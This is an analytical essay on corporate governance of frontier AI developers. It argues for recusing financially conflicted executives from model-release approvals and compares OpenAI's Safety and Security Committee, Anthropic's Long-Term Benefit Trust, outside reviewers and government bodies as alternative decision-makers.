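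A company can instead exclude anyone whose stake exceeds a fixed sum, say $1 million. This rule doesn't require anyone to accuse a colleague, and an auditor can check the figures. But the sum is hard to choose. A low limit may exclude almost everyone who understands the model, since AI developers pay their senior staff largely in shares. If the limit is high, people can take part even when their stake, say $900,000, is most of their wealth. A $900,000 stake would also cross a $1 million limit if the share price rose by an eighth, so it is better to value stakes on one fixed date each year. No limit on shareholdings will exclude an executive who owns no shares but badly wants to beat a rival.

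Under the last design, the company lists the kinds of decision that holders of named offices must step aside from, regardless of what they own. For example, the chief executive might never take part in approving the release of a model that testers think may be dangerous. The rule covers conflicts that come from ambition as well as money, everyone knows it months ahead, and applying it insults no one. Anthropic's extra approval for marginal-risk arguments also depends on the kind of decision, but it adds approvers without removing any.

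When a rule lists the decisions from which an executive must step aside, the list is its weak point. Someone may keep a release off the list by calling it a "preview" or by finding that the model lacks the listed capability. If the list is too long, the executive's substitutes will face a decision every few weeks and may start approving out of habit. The rule also excludes an executive who has no stake in the decision and knows more about the model than anyone else.

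I would not expect any of these designs to work well alone, and a drafter can use each where it fits best. The officers who normally approve releases nearly all hold large stakes, so a case-by-case ruling would come out the same way each time, and a list of decisions is simpler. A low financial limit suits the people who replace them, because the company can choose people who meet it. Declarations can deal with whatever remains. A short version might read:

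> If the company's testers report that a model may have reached a dangerous capability, the chief executive and the officers who report to him take no part in approving its further training, internal use or release. They also take no part in finding that the model lacks the capability. Nobody with more than $50,000 in company shares may decide in their place. Anyone else with a personal reason to prefer one outcome must declare that reason.

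The testers' report triggers this rule, so executives cannot avoid it by finding that the model is safe. The rule should also apply to changes to the capability's definition.

### OpenAI's 2019 voting rule

OpenAI once had a rule that depended on both a director's financial stake and the type of decision. In March 2019 it created a for-profit partnership to raise money, under the control of its non-profit board. OpenAI (2019) announced that only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the partnership at one time, and that "only board members without such stakes can vote" on decisions where investors' interests and the non-profit's mission "may conflict". The only example it gave of such a decision was payouts to investors and employees.

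The phrase "may conflict" is broad and would seem to cover the release of a profitable but risky model. But the announcement did not name anyone to decide whether a particular release was covered. The rule also applied only to voting, so a director with a stake could argue for a release and then abstain from the vote.

The published wording also leaves open whether a director "holds" a stake that belongs to his foundation. Reid Hoffman sat on the board, and his charitable foundation was one of the partnership's investors. A bigger gap was that a test based on stakes would have let Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, vote on every release. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) lists him among the directors who could have no financial interest in the partnership as of 2023.

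OpenAI warned in 2019 that it might "update our implementation as the world changes", and in October 2025 it replaced its for-profit arm with a public benefit corporation. *Our structure*, OpenAI's description of the current arrangements, contains no voting rule for directors with stakes. The charter clause on safety now limits the reasons directors may consider. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also require most of the for-profit company's directors to be independent. Fried and Reiter quote the requirement, under which independent directors are not employees or managers and have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". The board decides who qualifies.

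The 2019 rule barred a director from voting on a particular decision, whereas the current rule requires a majority of directors to be independent in general and lets the others vote too. Altman has left the SSC but sits on both boards, and OpenAI's description of its structure includes nothing that would keep him from voting on a release.

### Reviewers, officials and judges

Anthropic's conflict rule for outside reviewers sets no minimum financial stake, so a single share would disqualify a reviewer. Its test for personal ties is narrower, defining close personal relationships as "family relationships, romantic relationships, or shared living arrangements", which leaves out old friends and former colleagues. The policy also warns against reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on continued work for Anthropic and similar companies. This warning is useful because people can depend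 on a company without owning any of it.

Paul Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI Foundation's board and the SSC came with a broader recusal. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models. In his government job he will recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations", according to the OpenAI Foundation. The recusal from all evaluations matters because a harsh evaluation of a competitor's model could help OpenAI as much as a favorable evaluation of its own. It also means the government loses his help with evaluating frontier models, which he had worked on there.

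US federal ethics law makes it a crime for officials to take part "personally and substantially" in a matter that affects their own financial interests. The statute also counts the interests of an official's spouse and any organisation the official serves as a director, so a board seat can create a conflict even if the official owns no shares. Taking part includes giving advice and making recommendations. OpenAI's 2019 rule would have been much stronger if it had defined taking part this way.

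Federal judges must step aside whenever their impartiality "might reasonably be questioned", and from any case in which they have a financial interest in a party, however small. Under this test, nobody has to prove what a judge was actually thinking. Applied to AI companies, it would exclude almost every founder from every release decision. A list of decisions that require recusal would have roughly the same effect and cause less argument.

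### Disclosures and disputes

Executives may not declare a conflict if the form leaves it out, so an annual form should cover shares and options, planned sales, loans secured on shares, bonuses, relatives' jobs, and investments in suppliers, customers and rivals. Before each decision, the company's lawyer should also ask everyone involved how many dollars they would gain or lose if the company released the model now instead of in three months. The decision-makers need to see the answers, and the company can publish a summary with the amounts in broad ranges.

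There will be disputes over whether an executive must step aside. In American courts, a judge whose impartiality is challenged often rules on the challenge first, and a higher court can review the ruling. Companies have no comparable appeal, so the challenged executive should not make the first ruling. The remaining disinterested directors can decide instead, within perhaps two days. If they split evenly, the executive stays out. With an unnecessary recusal, the company loses one opinion, which the directors can still get by asking the executive questions, while a conflicted vote could taint the whole decision.

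### When everyone has a conflict

Courts have an old exception to recusal, the rule of necessity, which lets judges hear a case when every available judge has a stake in it. The US Supreme Court applied the rule in *United States v. Will* (1980), a dispute over federal judges' pay, because the case affected all of the judges who could decide it.

This exception should not extend to AI companies, even when every director holds shares, because a company does not have to release a model the way a court has to settle the dispute in front of it. If nobody qualified is available to decide, the company should not release the model until it finds someone. It could appoint two directors without shares or ask an existing outside body. Anthropic, for instance, has the LTBT, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as "financially disinterested".

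Waiting can be dangerous, for example when a deployed model needs an urgent security fix that also changes its safeguards. In such cases, the rule could let the least conflicted directors approve the change for 30 days if they disclose their interests and explain why they could not wait. The exception should not cover a new model merely because a rival has just released one.

### What full recusal requires

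The rule has to cover each way a chief executive might influence the outcome. Full recusal has five parts:

- He does not vote, and nobody votes on his instructions.
- He is absent while the others deliberate, including from calls and message threads.
- He does not lobby. He may not press the decision-makers, or have an investor or a member of staff do it for him.
- He does not choose the committee's members or its advisers, and he does not set their pay.
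- He does not edit the evidence. The testers' report reaches the committee at the same time as it reaches him, or earlier.

The last two are probably the easiest to forget, because much of this work happens before anyone has scheduled a decision. At OpenAI, the chief executive or his designee appoints the Safety Advisory Group, and at Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO receive the draft risk assessment before the Board does. To fix this, OpenAI would have to change who appoints the group and Anthropic would have to change who receives the draft first, but neither would have to change its voting rules.

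The committee may still need what the chief executive knows. He may be the only person who can explain why a training run went wrong or what the company has promised a customer. The committee can send him written questions and then interview him, with full minutes taken and a member of the testing team present to correct any factual errors. He leaves before the committee discusses his answers, and the questions and answers go into the record of the decision.

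A recused executive may also want to say what he thinks the committee should do. Banning that seems pointless, since everybody will guess his view. It is better to let him submit one signed statement, which the testers can read and answer. If he later calls a committee member with a further argument, he has broken the recusal, even if everything he says is true.

### The one-way rule

Under the one-way rule, an executive may stop a release alone but may not approve one alone. His financial interests and ambition usually favour release, so a decision to stop one needs less checking. A mistaken stop is also easier to undo than a mistaken release, because the company can still release the model a month later but cannot take back published weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

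The drafter has to define both stopping and approval. Stopping includes delaying a training run, adding a safeguard or withdrawing a model from use. Approval includes lifting a stop, weakening a safeguard or raising a threshold. If lifting a stop didn't count as approval, a chief executive could stop a model on Monday and restart it on Friday without anyone else's agreement.

OpenAI already has something like half of this rule. Its SSC can halt a release even where the company's risk thresholds would permit it, according to the agreement with the attorneys general that Fried and Reiter quote. That power belongs to a committee, but the one-way rule would give the same power to the chief executive and take away his power to approve releases.

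An executive may also order a stop out of self-interest. Federal ethics law prohibits a conflicted official from disapproving something as well as from approving it, since an official with shares in one company could profit by blocking another. An AI executive might own part of a competitor, or want to deprive a rival team inside his own company of resources. Some delays are also harmful, for example if the model would help hospitals repair a security flaw. The executive should therefore give written reasons for a stop, and the committee should review any stop that lasts more than a month. He does not vote on whether to lift it.

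### What a three-month delay costs

Suppose an executive owns $10 billion in company shares, while a director owns none and earns a fee of $400,000 a year. The new model accounts for 40 percent of the company's value, and investors discount future profits at 10 percent a year, so they value $1.10 next year at $1 today. All these figures are invented.

If the model's profits all arrive three months late, they lose 1 − 1.10^(−0.25), or about 2.4 percent, of their present value. That lowers the whole company's value by 0.94 percent and costs the executive $94 million. If customers worth 4 percent of the company's value also leave for rivals during the delay and never return, he loses another $400 million.

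The director loses nothing through shares, but she may worry about her seat. If supporting the delay raises her chance of losing it by 10 percentage points, and she would otherwise serve three more years, her expected loss is 10 percent of $1.2 million, or $120,000.

| Effect of the delay | Executive | Director |
|---|---|---|
| Profits arrive later | −$94 million | 0 |
| Customers leave for good | −$400 million | 0 |
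| Risk of losing the seat | Not counted | −$120,000 |
| Total | −$494 million | −$120,000 |

The executive's loss is about 4,100 times the director's. But if her savings come to $2 million, she stands to lose 6 percent of them, while he stands to lose 4.9 percent of his shareholding. A director without shares is therefore a big improvement only if she cannot easily lose her job for saying no. A single fixed term, with no reappointment and no removal over a safety vote, would bring her expected loss close to zero.

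### Should founders have to step aside?

Recusal would remove some of the most knowledgeable people from the decision. A founder who has trained models for ten years may notice that a reassuring test result is an artefact of how the staff ran the test. The committee can question a recused executive on the record, but this helps only if it knows what to ask. The lost expertise matters most for thresholds that depend heavily on judgment, such as whether AI has begun to automate AI research.

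Recusal can also blur responsibility. Everyone knows whom to blame when a chief executive approves a disastrous release, but if a committee of part-time directors approves it, he can truthfully say he had no part in the decision. Fried and Reiter go further in their study of companies where self-appointed guardians of a mission can overrule investors. They call these guardians "agents without principals" because nobody can replace them and nothing rewards them for pursuing the mission well.

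The main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company Unilever bought in 2000. In 2021, its independent directors decided not to renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever overrode them, and the licensee gained a permanent right to sell in Israel. At OpenAI in November 2023, the board dismissed Altman, apparently in part over safety. About 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave, and the board agreed to reinstate him five days after the dismissal. All but one of the directors who still defended the dismissal then gave up their seats.

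These cases are weaker evidence against recusing an executive from a single release decision, because one board fired a chief executive and the other fought its parent company over a political dispute. Fried and Reiter also acknowledge that OpenAI's directors may have had reasons other than safety. But the OpenAI case suggests that a vote by disinterested people may not hold if nearly all the staff, many of them shareholders, want the opposite.

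The best argument for exempting founders is that they may be more cautious than the investors who would otherwise set the pace. Amodei provided some evidence for this in November 2026. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after a record offering that raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model does what people intend. He wrote that no incident had forced the decision.

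Anthropic also gave up some research capacity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the company's share-sale documents that it was playing down its willingness to pay for safety and would not slow down on its own, but Amodei then did so, at least a little.

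Altman has also paused training, but he said a security breach had forced OpenAI to do so, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That makes the pause weaker evidence of voluntary caution.

*AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares closed up 15.86 percent on the day of Amodei's announcement, adding about $190 billion to the company's value. A $10 billion holding would have gained almost $1.6 billion, so the cost calculated above may actually be a gain. It is hard to know how much of the rise came from the delay. The same report mentions bargain-hunting after the price had fallen below the offer price, and other technology shares also rose. Investors may also have already known about the delay, since the prospectus had disclosed a postponement of more than a month, according to *Anthropic Says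 Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Amodei could have ordered the same delay under the one-way rule, so none of this counts against it. His decision supports letting founders stop releases, but it is little evidence of whether they should approve them. His recusal would not give those decisions to investors, either. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, so the company could draw his replacements from directors chosen by trustees who hold no shares.

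Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much a company gives up by voluntarily delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages anyway. Another replied that moving so many researchers was costly, and a third said that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a related complaint about temporary slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

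Competition limits how much even a cautious founder can slow down. Amodei proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one, but Nolan notes that Anthropic will try only 14 days on its own. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, probably with international agreement. Recusal cannot solve this problem, because a committee at one company would face the same competition.

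Amodei's next decision will be a better test of the case for recusal. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, so someone must judge whether the new protections are good enough to start training. Under Anthropic's current policy, Amodei and the RSO would ordinarily make that judgment. Under the one-way rule, deciding that the protections are good enough would count as an approval, which Amodei could not give alone.

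## Choosing who decides instead

If a founder may stop a model but may not approve one alone, somebody else must be able to approve it. A developer could give that job to a safety committee of its own board, a committee of a non-profit parent, directors whom a trust elects, an internal safety officer, outside reviewers or a government body. Five questions help to compare them:

- How much money would a delay cost the people deciding?
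- Do they know enough about AI to notice a misleading test result?
- Do they see all the evidence, and as early as the executives do?
- Can they decide within days?
- Who can remove them, and whose interests must they serve?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is the closest working example of a special committee for AI safety. It has delayed model releases.

### How OpenAI's committee became independent

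OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, two weeks after both leaders of the company's team on long-term AI risk had resigned. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and advise the full board. Its members were four directors, Bret Taylor (the board's chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman (the chief executive), and five senior employees. Altman and people who worked for him therefore held six of the nine seats on a committee reviewing his own company.

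In September 2024 OpenAI turned the SSC into an independent oversight committee, and Altman left it. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who had joined the board a month earlier, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency. OpenAI said that its leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests of major models, and that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns.

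The board had granted these powers by its own vote and could have withdrawn them the same way. That became much harder in October 2025, when OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its restructuring. Its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) gives the SSC authority to require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. For example, if staff find that a model falls just short of the High level in biology, the company's framework lets the release go ahead, but the committee can still stop it. Without this power, the committee would depend on whoever wrote the thresholds.

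Other terms protect the committee itself:

- It remains a committee of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and cannot move to the for-profit company.
- Its chair may not be a director of the for-profit company, but may attend all of that board's meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- The Foundation must give the California Attorney General advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.
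- Neither party can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

The committee's wider right to approve safety-related actions is less certain. The agreement ties it to "current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and OpenAI has not published the board resolution of 15 September 2024 that defines the committee's authority. If members made requests and seldom gave orders before the recapitalization, the agreement may protect only that practice. The agreement provides separately for the power to halt a release, so that power does not depend on past practice.

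OpenAI could also try to renegotiate. One person told Fortune (2026) in June that they would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement, should its structure make it harder to go public at a good price.

### Two formal requests for delay

The best public evidence of how the committee works is Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a business. He said that the SSC had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more data before a final review had delayed models on many other occasions. He added that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the testimony in its September review of OpenAI's promises and counts the company as compliant on this point.

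This is sworn evidence that a committee of part-time directors has slowed a leading AI company. None of the other candidates has a comparable public record. Kolter's mention of a final review also suggests that the committee reviews major models before release, which OpenAI's published framework does not require.

But the evidence comes from the committee's own chair, and outsiders do not know which models he meant, what worried the committee or how long the delays lasted. OpenAI would have little reason to resist a three-day delay to finish a test, so a lack of resistance to a three-month delay would be much stronger evidence. It is also unclear whether the committee has ever ordered a halt or has only requested delays that management was willing to accept.

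### Two boards, mostly the same people

The Foundation appoints and can remove the for-profit company's directors. In September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the for-profit board, so they were in effect supervising themselves. Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not sit on the for-profit board. D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone, the members who joined him on the independent committee in 2024, sat on both boards.

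A director who sits on both boards has to remember which one she is serving. As a Foundation director, she owes her duty to the mission and the public. On the for-profit board, shareholders' returns also count, except on safety questions. The California agreement requires these directors to take annual training on their duties. The for-profit company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so one of the people explaining directors' loyalty to the non-profit works for the for-profit company.

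Not For Private Gain also lists six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

| Director | Commercial tie |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy and Retro Biosciences |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer |
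| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs BNY, a customer |

A customer does not always want a faster release. A bank such as BNY could suffer badly from a model that leaked its clients' data, so Vince has a reason to want that danger fixed, but he has no similar commercial reason to worry about a model that helps a stranger make a weapon. D'Angelo's tie matters most because OpenAI put him on the committee. Poe sells access to AI models, so D'Angelo could have a business interest in almost every release, and recusing himself each time would leave him little to do. It would be simpler to fill a seat like his with someone who doesn't have the tie.

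Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, thinks the 2025 settlement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier plans would have. But with so many shared directors, she said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

The Foundation itself has a lot of money at stake. When the restructuring closed, its 26 percent stake in the for-profit company was worth about $130 billion. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a value of $852 billion, including the new money. If OpenAI issued new shares for the whole amount, the Foundation's stake shrank to 22.3 percent (26 × (852 − 122) / 852), worth about $190 billion. A delay that took 5 percent off the company's value would then cost the Foundation $9.5 billion on paper. In March the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, so that loss would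 equal more than nine years of spending at $1 billion a year.

Ordinary shareholders also have some influence over shared directors. Not For Private Gain explained after the restructuring that shareholders can remove directors of the for-profit company by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share were voted and the Foundation used its 22.3 percent to keep a director, about 86 percent of the remaining votes would have to be for removing her. Even then she would keep her Foundation seat, and with it her place on the SSC. A committee that belongs to a non-profit parent is therefore harder for investors to punish than one that belongs to the company's own board.

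### Whether Christiano's appointment meets the requirement

Both attorneys general required OpenAI to reduce the overlap between the Foundation and for-profit boards within a year of the restructuring, which closed on 28 October 2025. Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July 2026, adding two shared directors. In September the OpenAI Foundation put Christiano on its board and the SSC, but made him only a non-voting observer on the for-profit board.

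The Delaware Department of Justice asked for at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, "who will not serve on the PBC Board". Kolter and Christiano meet that requirement. Observing the PBC Board's meetings cannot disqualify Christiano, even though an observer may come to think like the directors around him. The same agreement gives Kolter full observation rights and still counts him as a director who sits only on the Foundation's board.

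The California text is less clear, because it requires that "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the Foundation), besides the SSC's chair, serve only on the non-profit's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not qualify, and one of the earlier directors should have given up the for-profit seat. If it means a director in office at the one-year deadline, he qualifies. The second reading is more natural, since the promise concerns the board's make-up a year later, and it also fits Delaware's wording. Not For Private Gain had good reason to read the clause strictly, but it urged OpenAI to name a second director for the Foundation alone and did not insist that this person already be on the board.

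The appointment therefore very probably meets the requirement, but the requirement is modest. Adding Christiano to the ten directors serving in September makes eleven, nine of whom still sit on both boards.

He adds more to the committee's competence. Before his government work, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback. He can probably judge for himself whether a safety test was any good. Somebody applying a strict financial limit would still ask whether he kept any OpenAI equity.

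### The trust that elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a more distant role, since it chooses directors while executives normally decide about models. In 2023 Anthropic regarded the trust as "a kind of modest experiment" (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). A large enough majority of stockholders could check the trustees, and the majority needed would grow over time, as the technology became more powerful.

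Anthropic set out a more elaborate arrangement in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, ahead of its stock market listing. It has five classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
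| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The single Class F share decides most questions put to a general shareholder vote, including who fills the seats that the trust does not control. It carries about 50.1% of the votes, and that percentage does not fall when Anthropic sells more stock. But Dario Amodei cannot cast these votes by himself. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that if most of the continuing founders cannot agree, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders.

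#### How the trustees get their seats

The trust has room for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. In October they added Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Neither management nor investors can vote a trustee out at the end of a term, but a trustee who annoys the other trustees can lose the seat within a year. The founders also helped choose the original trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the structure is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

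The ban on financial stakes covers the trustees but not the directors they elect, so a Class T director may own shares. A company that wanted such directors to decide in place of a conflicted executive would have to check their holdings separately.

#### Four seats out of seven

The trust elects four of the seven directors, so its majority depends on a single seat. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) described the board as it stood on 7 October, before the listing. Dario and Daniela Amodei held the two seats that common shareholders filled, and an investors' representative held another. The trust had filled only three of its four seats, because one of its directors had resigned in May. If the board split three against three, the chief executive broke the tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote.

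That condition is a small recusal rule, and its effect depends on what "conflict" means. Under Delaware's definition, Amodei's shares would probably not have disqualified him from breaking a tie over releasing a model, but under a broader definition they could have.

Recusal would also strengthen the trust. If both Amodeis stepped aside from a decision on a model, a full board would have five directors left, four of them chosen by the trustees. With the vacancy, the trust's directors would still hold three of the four votes. A recusal rule therefore protects the trust's majority when a seat is empty or one of its directors disagrees with the others.

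#### Whether the trust can stop a model

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the trust can stop company decisions. According to Popular AI, Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both descriptions are partly right. The trustees can withhold their approval from a decision that relies heavily on the marginal-risk argument. The company must also notify them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives their directors time to object. For an ordinary release, they can only influence the board or replace directors.

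Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit mandate for management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The rule that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide appears only in the safety policy, so the board could change it without asking shareholders.

Anthropic has a board committee that could take over these decisions. Its safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026. Both hold seats that the trust fills. They know how to run large organisations, and Narasimhan knows from medicine how to weigh evidence of harm, but neither is an AI researcher. The committee is also so small that one illness or conflict of interest would leave a single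 person deciding.

According to the prospectus, the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it need not have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on that committee. If the committee also proposes who sits on the safety committee, as is common, she should stay out of that choice.

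#### When founders and employees can overrule it

The founders' 50.1 percent does not let them elect or remove the trust's directors. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. The founders would use their Class F share, and the employees their Class E stock, which carries votes only on specified matters. Fortune reported in June that, before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement.

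Requiring both founders and staff to agree before the trustees can be overruled protects against a founder who simply dislikes a decision, but it is a much weaker safeguard if the dispute is about a delay that lowers the value of everyone's shares. Founders and staff would have the same financial reason to overrule the trustees, and they are also the groups that defeated OpenAI's board in November 2023. The trust may be safest on matters that staff care about for reasons other than money. Anthropic's staff might well side with the trustees on an obvious danger, but it is hard to be confident that they would do so on a close call about a lucrative model.

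The balance will shift if most of the founders leave and their special share disappears. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The board would also split into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, which would help a director who had voted against a release because she would seldom be close to re-election.

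### A mandatory committee at AI startups

OpenAI strengthened its committee under pressure from two attorneys general, and Anthropic designed its own structure. A younger company may do neither. The law professors Fan and Nguyen propose making a board safety committee mandatory at AI startups.

A required committee has clear advantages over a voluntary one. A founder could not dissolve it after losing an argument with it, and a careful company would not be the only one to accept the delays. US law already takes this approach to financial accounts. Since 2002 it has required stock exchanges to make listed companies have audit committees of independent directors, so the choice is not left to each chief executive.

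But startup boards differ from those of listed companies. A startup might have five directors, made up of two founders, two investors and one outsider whom the founders and investors chose together. The founders run the company and the investors want a return, so the outsider is the only plausible member of the committee. She could hardly do the work alone, and she owes her seat to the people she would have to refuse. The requirement would help only if the company also had to add directors, perhaps nominated by an outside body.

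Deciding which companies to cover would also be difficult. Most AI startups build products on models that somebody else trained, and they may never face a threshold decision. Google, Meta and Microsoft are not startups. A rule based on what a company's models can do, or on how much computing power it uses for training, would cover the dangerous cases more accurately than one based on the company's age or size.

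A mandatory committee may also be ineffective. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, had an audit committee chaired by an accounting professor who had been dean of Stanford's business school. His expertise and formal title did not help much when management and the auditors presented misleading figures. This is a reason to add powers to the proposal rather than drop the committee. A legal minimum of two or three disinterested members would at least give those powers to somebody other than the chief executive.

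### Officers, outside reviewers and governments

An internal safety officer has the best access and can act fastest. Anthropic's RSO can talk to the testers every day and can understand a strange result before an outside director has read about it. But such an officer typically owns shares and works for the executive whose decision is in question. A company could pay the officer in cash and let only disinterested directors appoint or dismiss them. European Union banking law similarly bars a bank from removing its head of risk management without the prior approval of the board in its supervisory role. These changes would make the officer well suited to stopping a model, but the officer would still face the pressure of working alongside colleagues who have spent a year building it, so approving a model should also require someone else's consent.

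Outside reviewers such as METR can be expert and financially independent, but the developer decides what they may see and whether to invite them again. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to have outside evaluators work inside the company even if its rivals do not, which should improve their access. Making them responsible for the final decision would still be odd, because a reviewer can judge whether a model helps people make weapons but has no particular authority to weigh that danger against the model's benefits. If reviewers could refuse a release, the developer's shareholders might also sue them, or its customers might lobby them. Reviewers are more useful if they report what they find and someone else has to answer them in writing.

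A government body could serve the public most directly, and it could apply one standard to every developer, so that no company lost ground by waiting. The legislature would have to empower it, because a company can promise to wait for an agency's opinion but cannot give the agency legal authority. Speed is another difficulty. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to finish a standard review of a new drug in about ten months, whereas Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 about two months apart.

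Governments may also have interests of their own. The US government buys AI systems for its armed forces, and OpenAI has a contract with the Pentagon. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the government a 5 percent stake. A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth about $43 billion at the company's March valuation. The government would then gain from a profitable release much as other shareholders do.

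Governments, developers and reviewers also compete for the same few experts. If others recuse themselves from government work as Christiano did, a country could end up with excellent company committees but a weaker agency.

### The candidates side by side

The ratings below describe each candidate as companies and governments have usually arranged it so far. Careful drafting could improve most of them.

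| Candidate | Financial disinterest | Technical competence | Access to information | Speed | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board safety committee | Mixed; directors often own shares | Often low | Good on paper, but through management | Days | Whoever elects the board |
| Non-profit parent's committee | Good for members without business ties; the parent may own a large stake | Good at OpenAI since Christiano joined | Depends on agreements with the company | Days | The non-profit's board and its mission |
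| Directors elected by a trust | Trustees have no stake; directors may | Varies | Same as other directors | Days | The trustees |
| Internal safety officer | Poor | High | Excellent | Hours | Usually the chief executive |
| Outside reviewers | Good if the company bars financial ties | High | Whatever the company allows | Weeks | The company that invites them |
| Government body | Good, unless the state owns shares or is a large customer | High in a few agencies | Good only with legal powers | Probably months | Elected officials |

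A committee of three to five directors is probably the best choice now available for deciding on approval. It can meet within days, and directors, unlike outsiders, have a legal right to the company's information. A trust or non-profit parent should choose the members, so that the chief executive cannot replace them after a refusal. No member should own shares or run one of the company's large customers, and at least two should be able to read a technical evaluation without help. The safety officer and the outside reviewers can supply evidence, and the officer can stop a model while the committee considers it.

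OpenAI could do this by replacing the SSC members who also sit on the for-profit board. Anthropic would have to add technical members to its safety and risk committee and change its policy so that the committee, instead of Amodei and the RSO, gives final approval.

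## Giving the committee real power and independent information

Giving a committee final approval over a release helps only if the committee can refuse and can find out for itself whether it should. Delaware judges have seen committees of respectable directors approve whatever a controlling stockholder wanted, and they have worked out what to check before trusting a committee's decision.

### Three committees in court

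Grupo México was the controlling stockholder of Southern Peru Copper, a listed mining company. In 2004 it asked Southern Peru to buy Minera México, a private mining company that Grupo México owned almost entirely, for about $3 billion in Southern Peru shares. Southern Peru's board told a committee of four directors to "evaluate" the deal.

The committee's bankers first valued Minera at over $1 billion less than the asking price. The committee then looked for a way to justify the price, mainly by assuming that Southern Peru's own shares were worth less than their market price. It recommended a deal close to the original terms, though it could have refused or looked for something better to buy.

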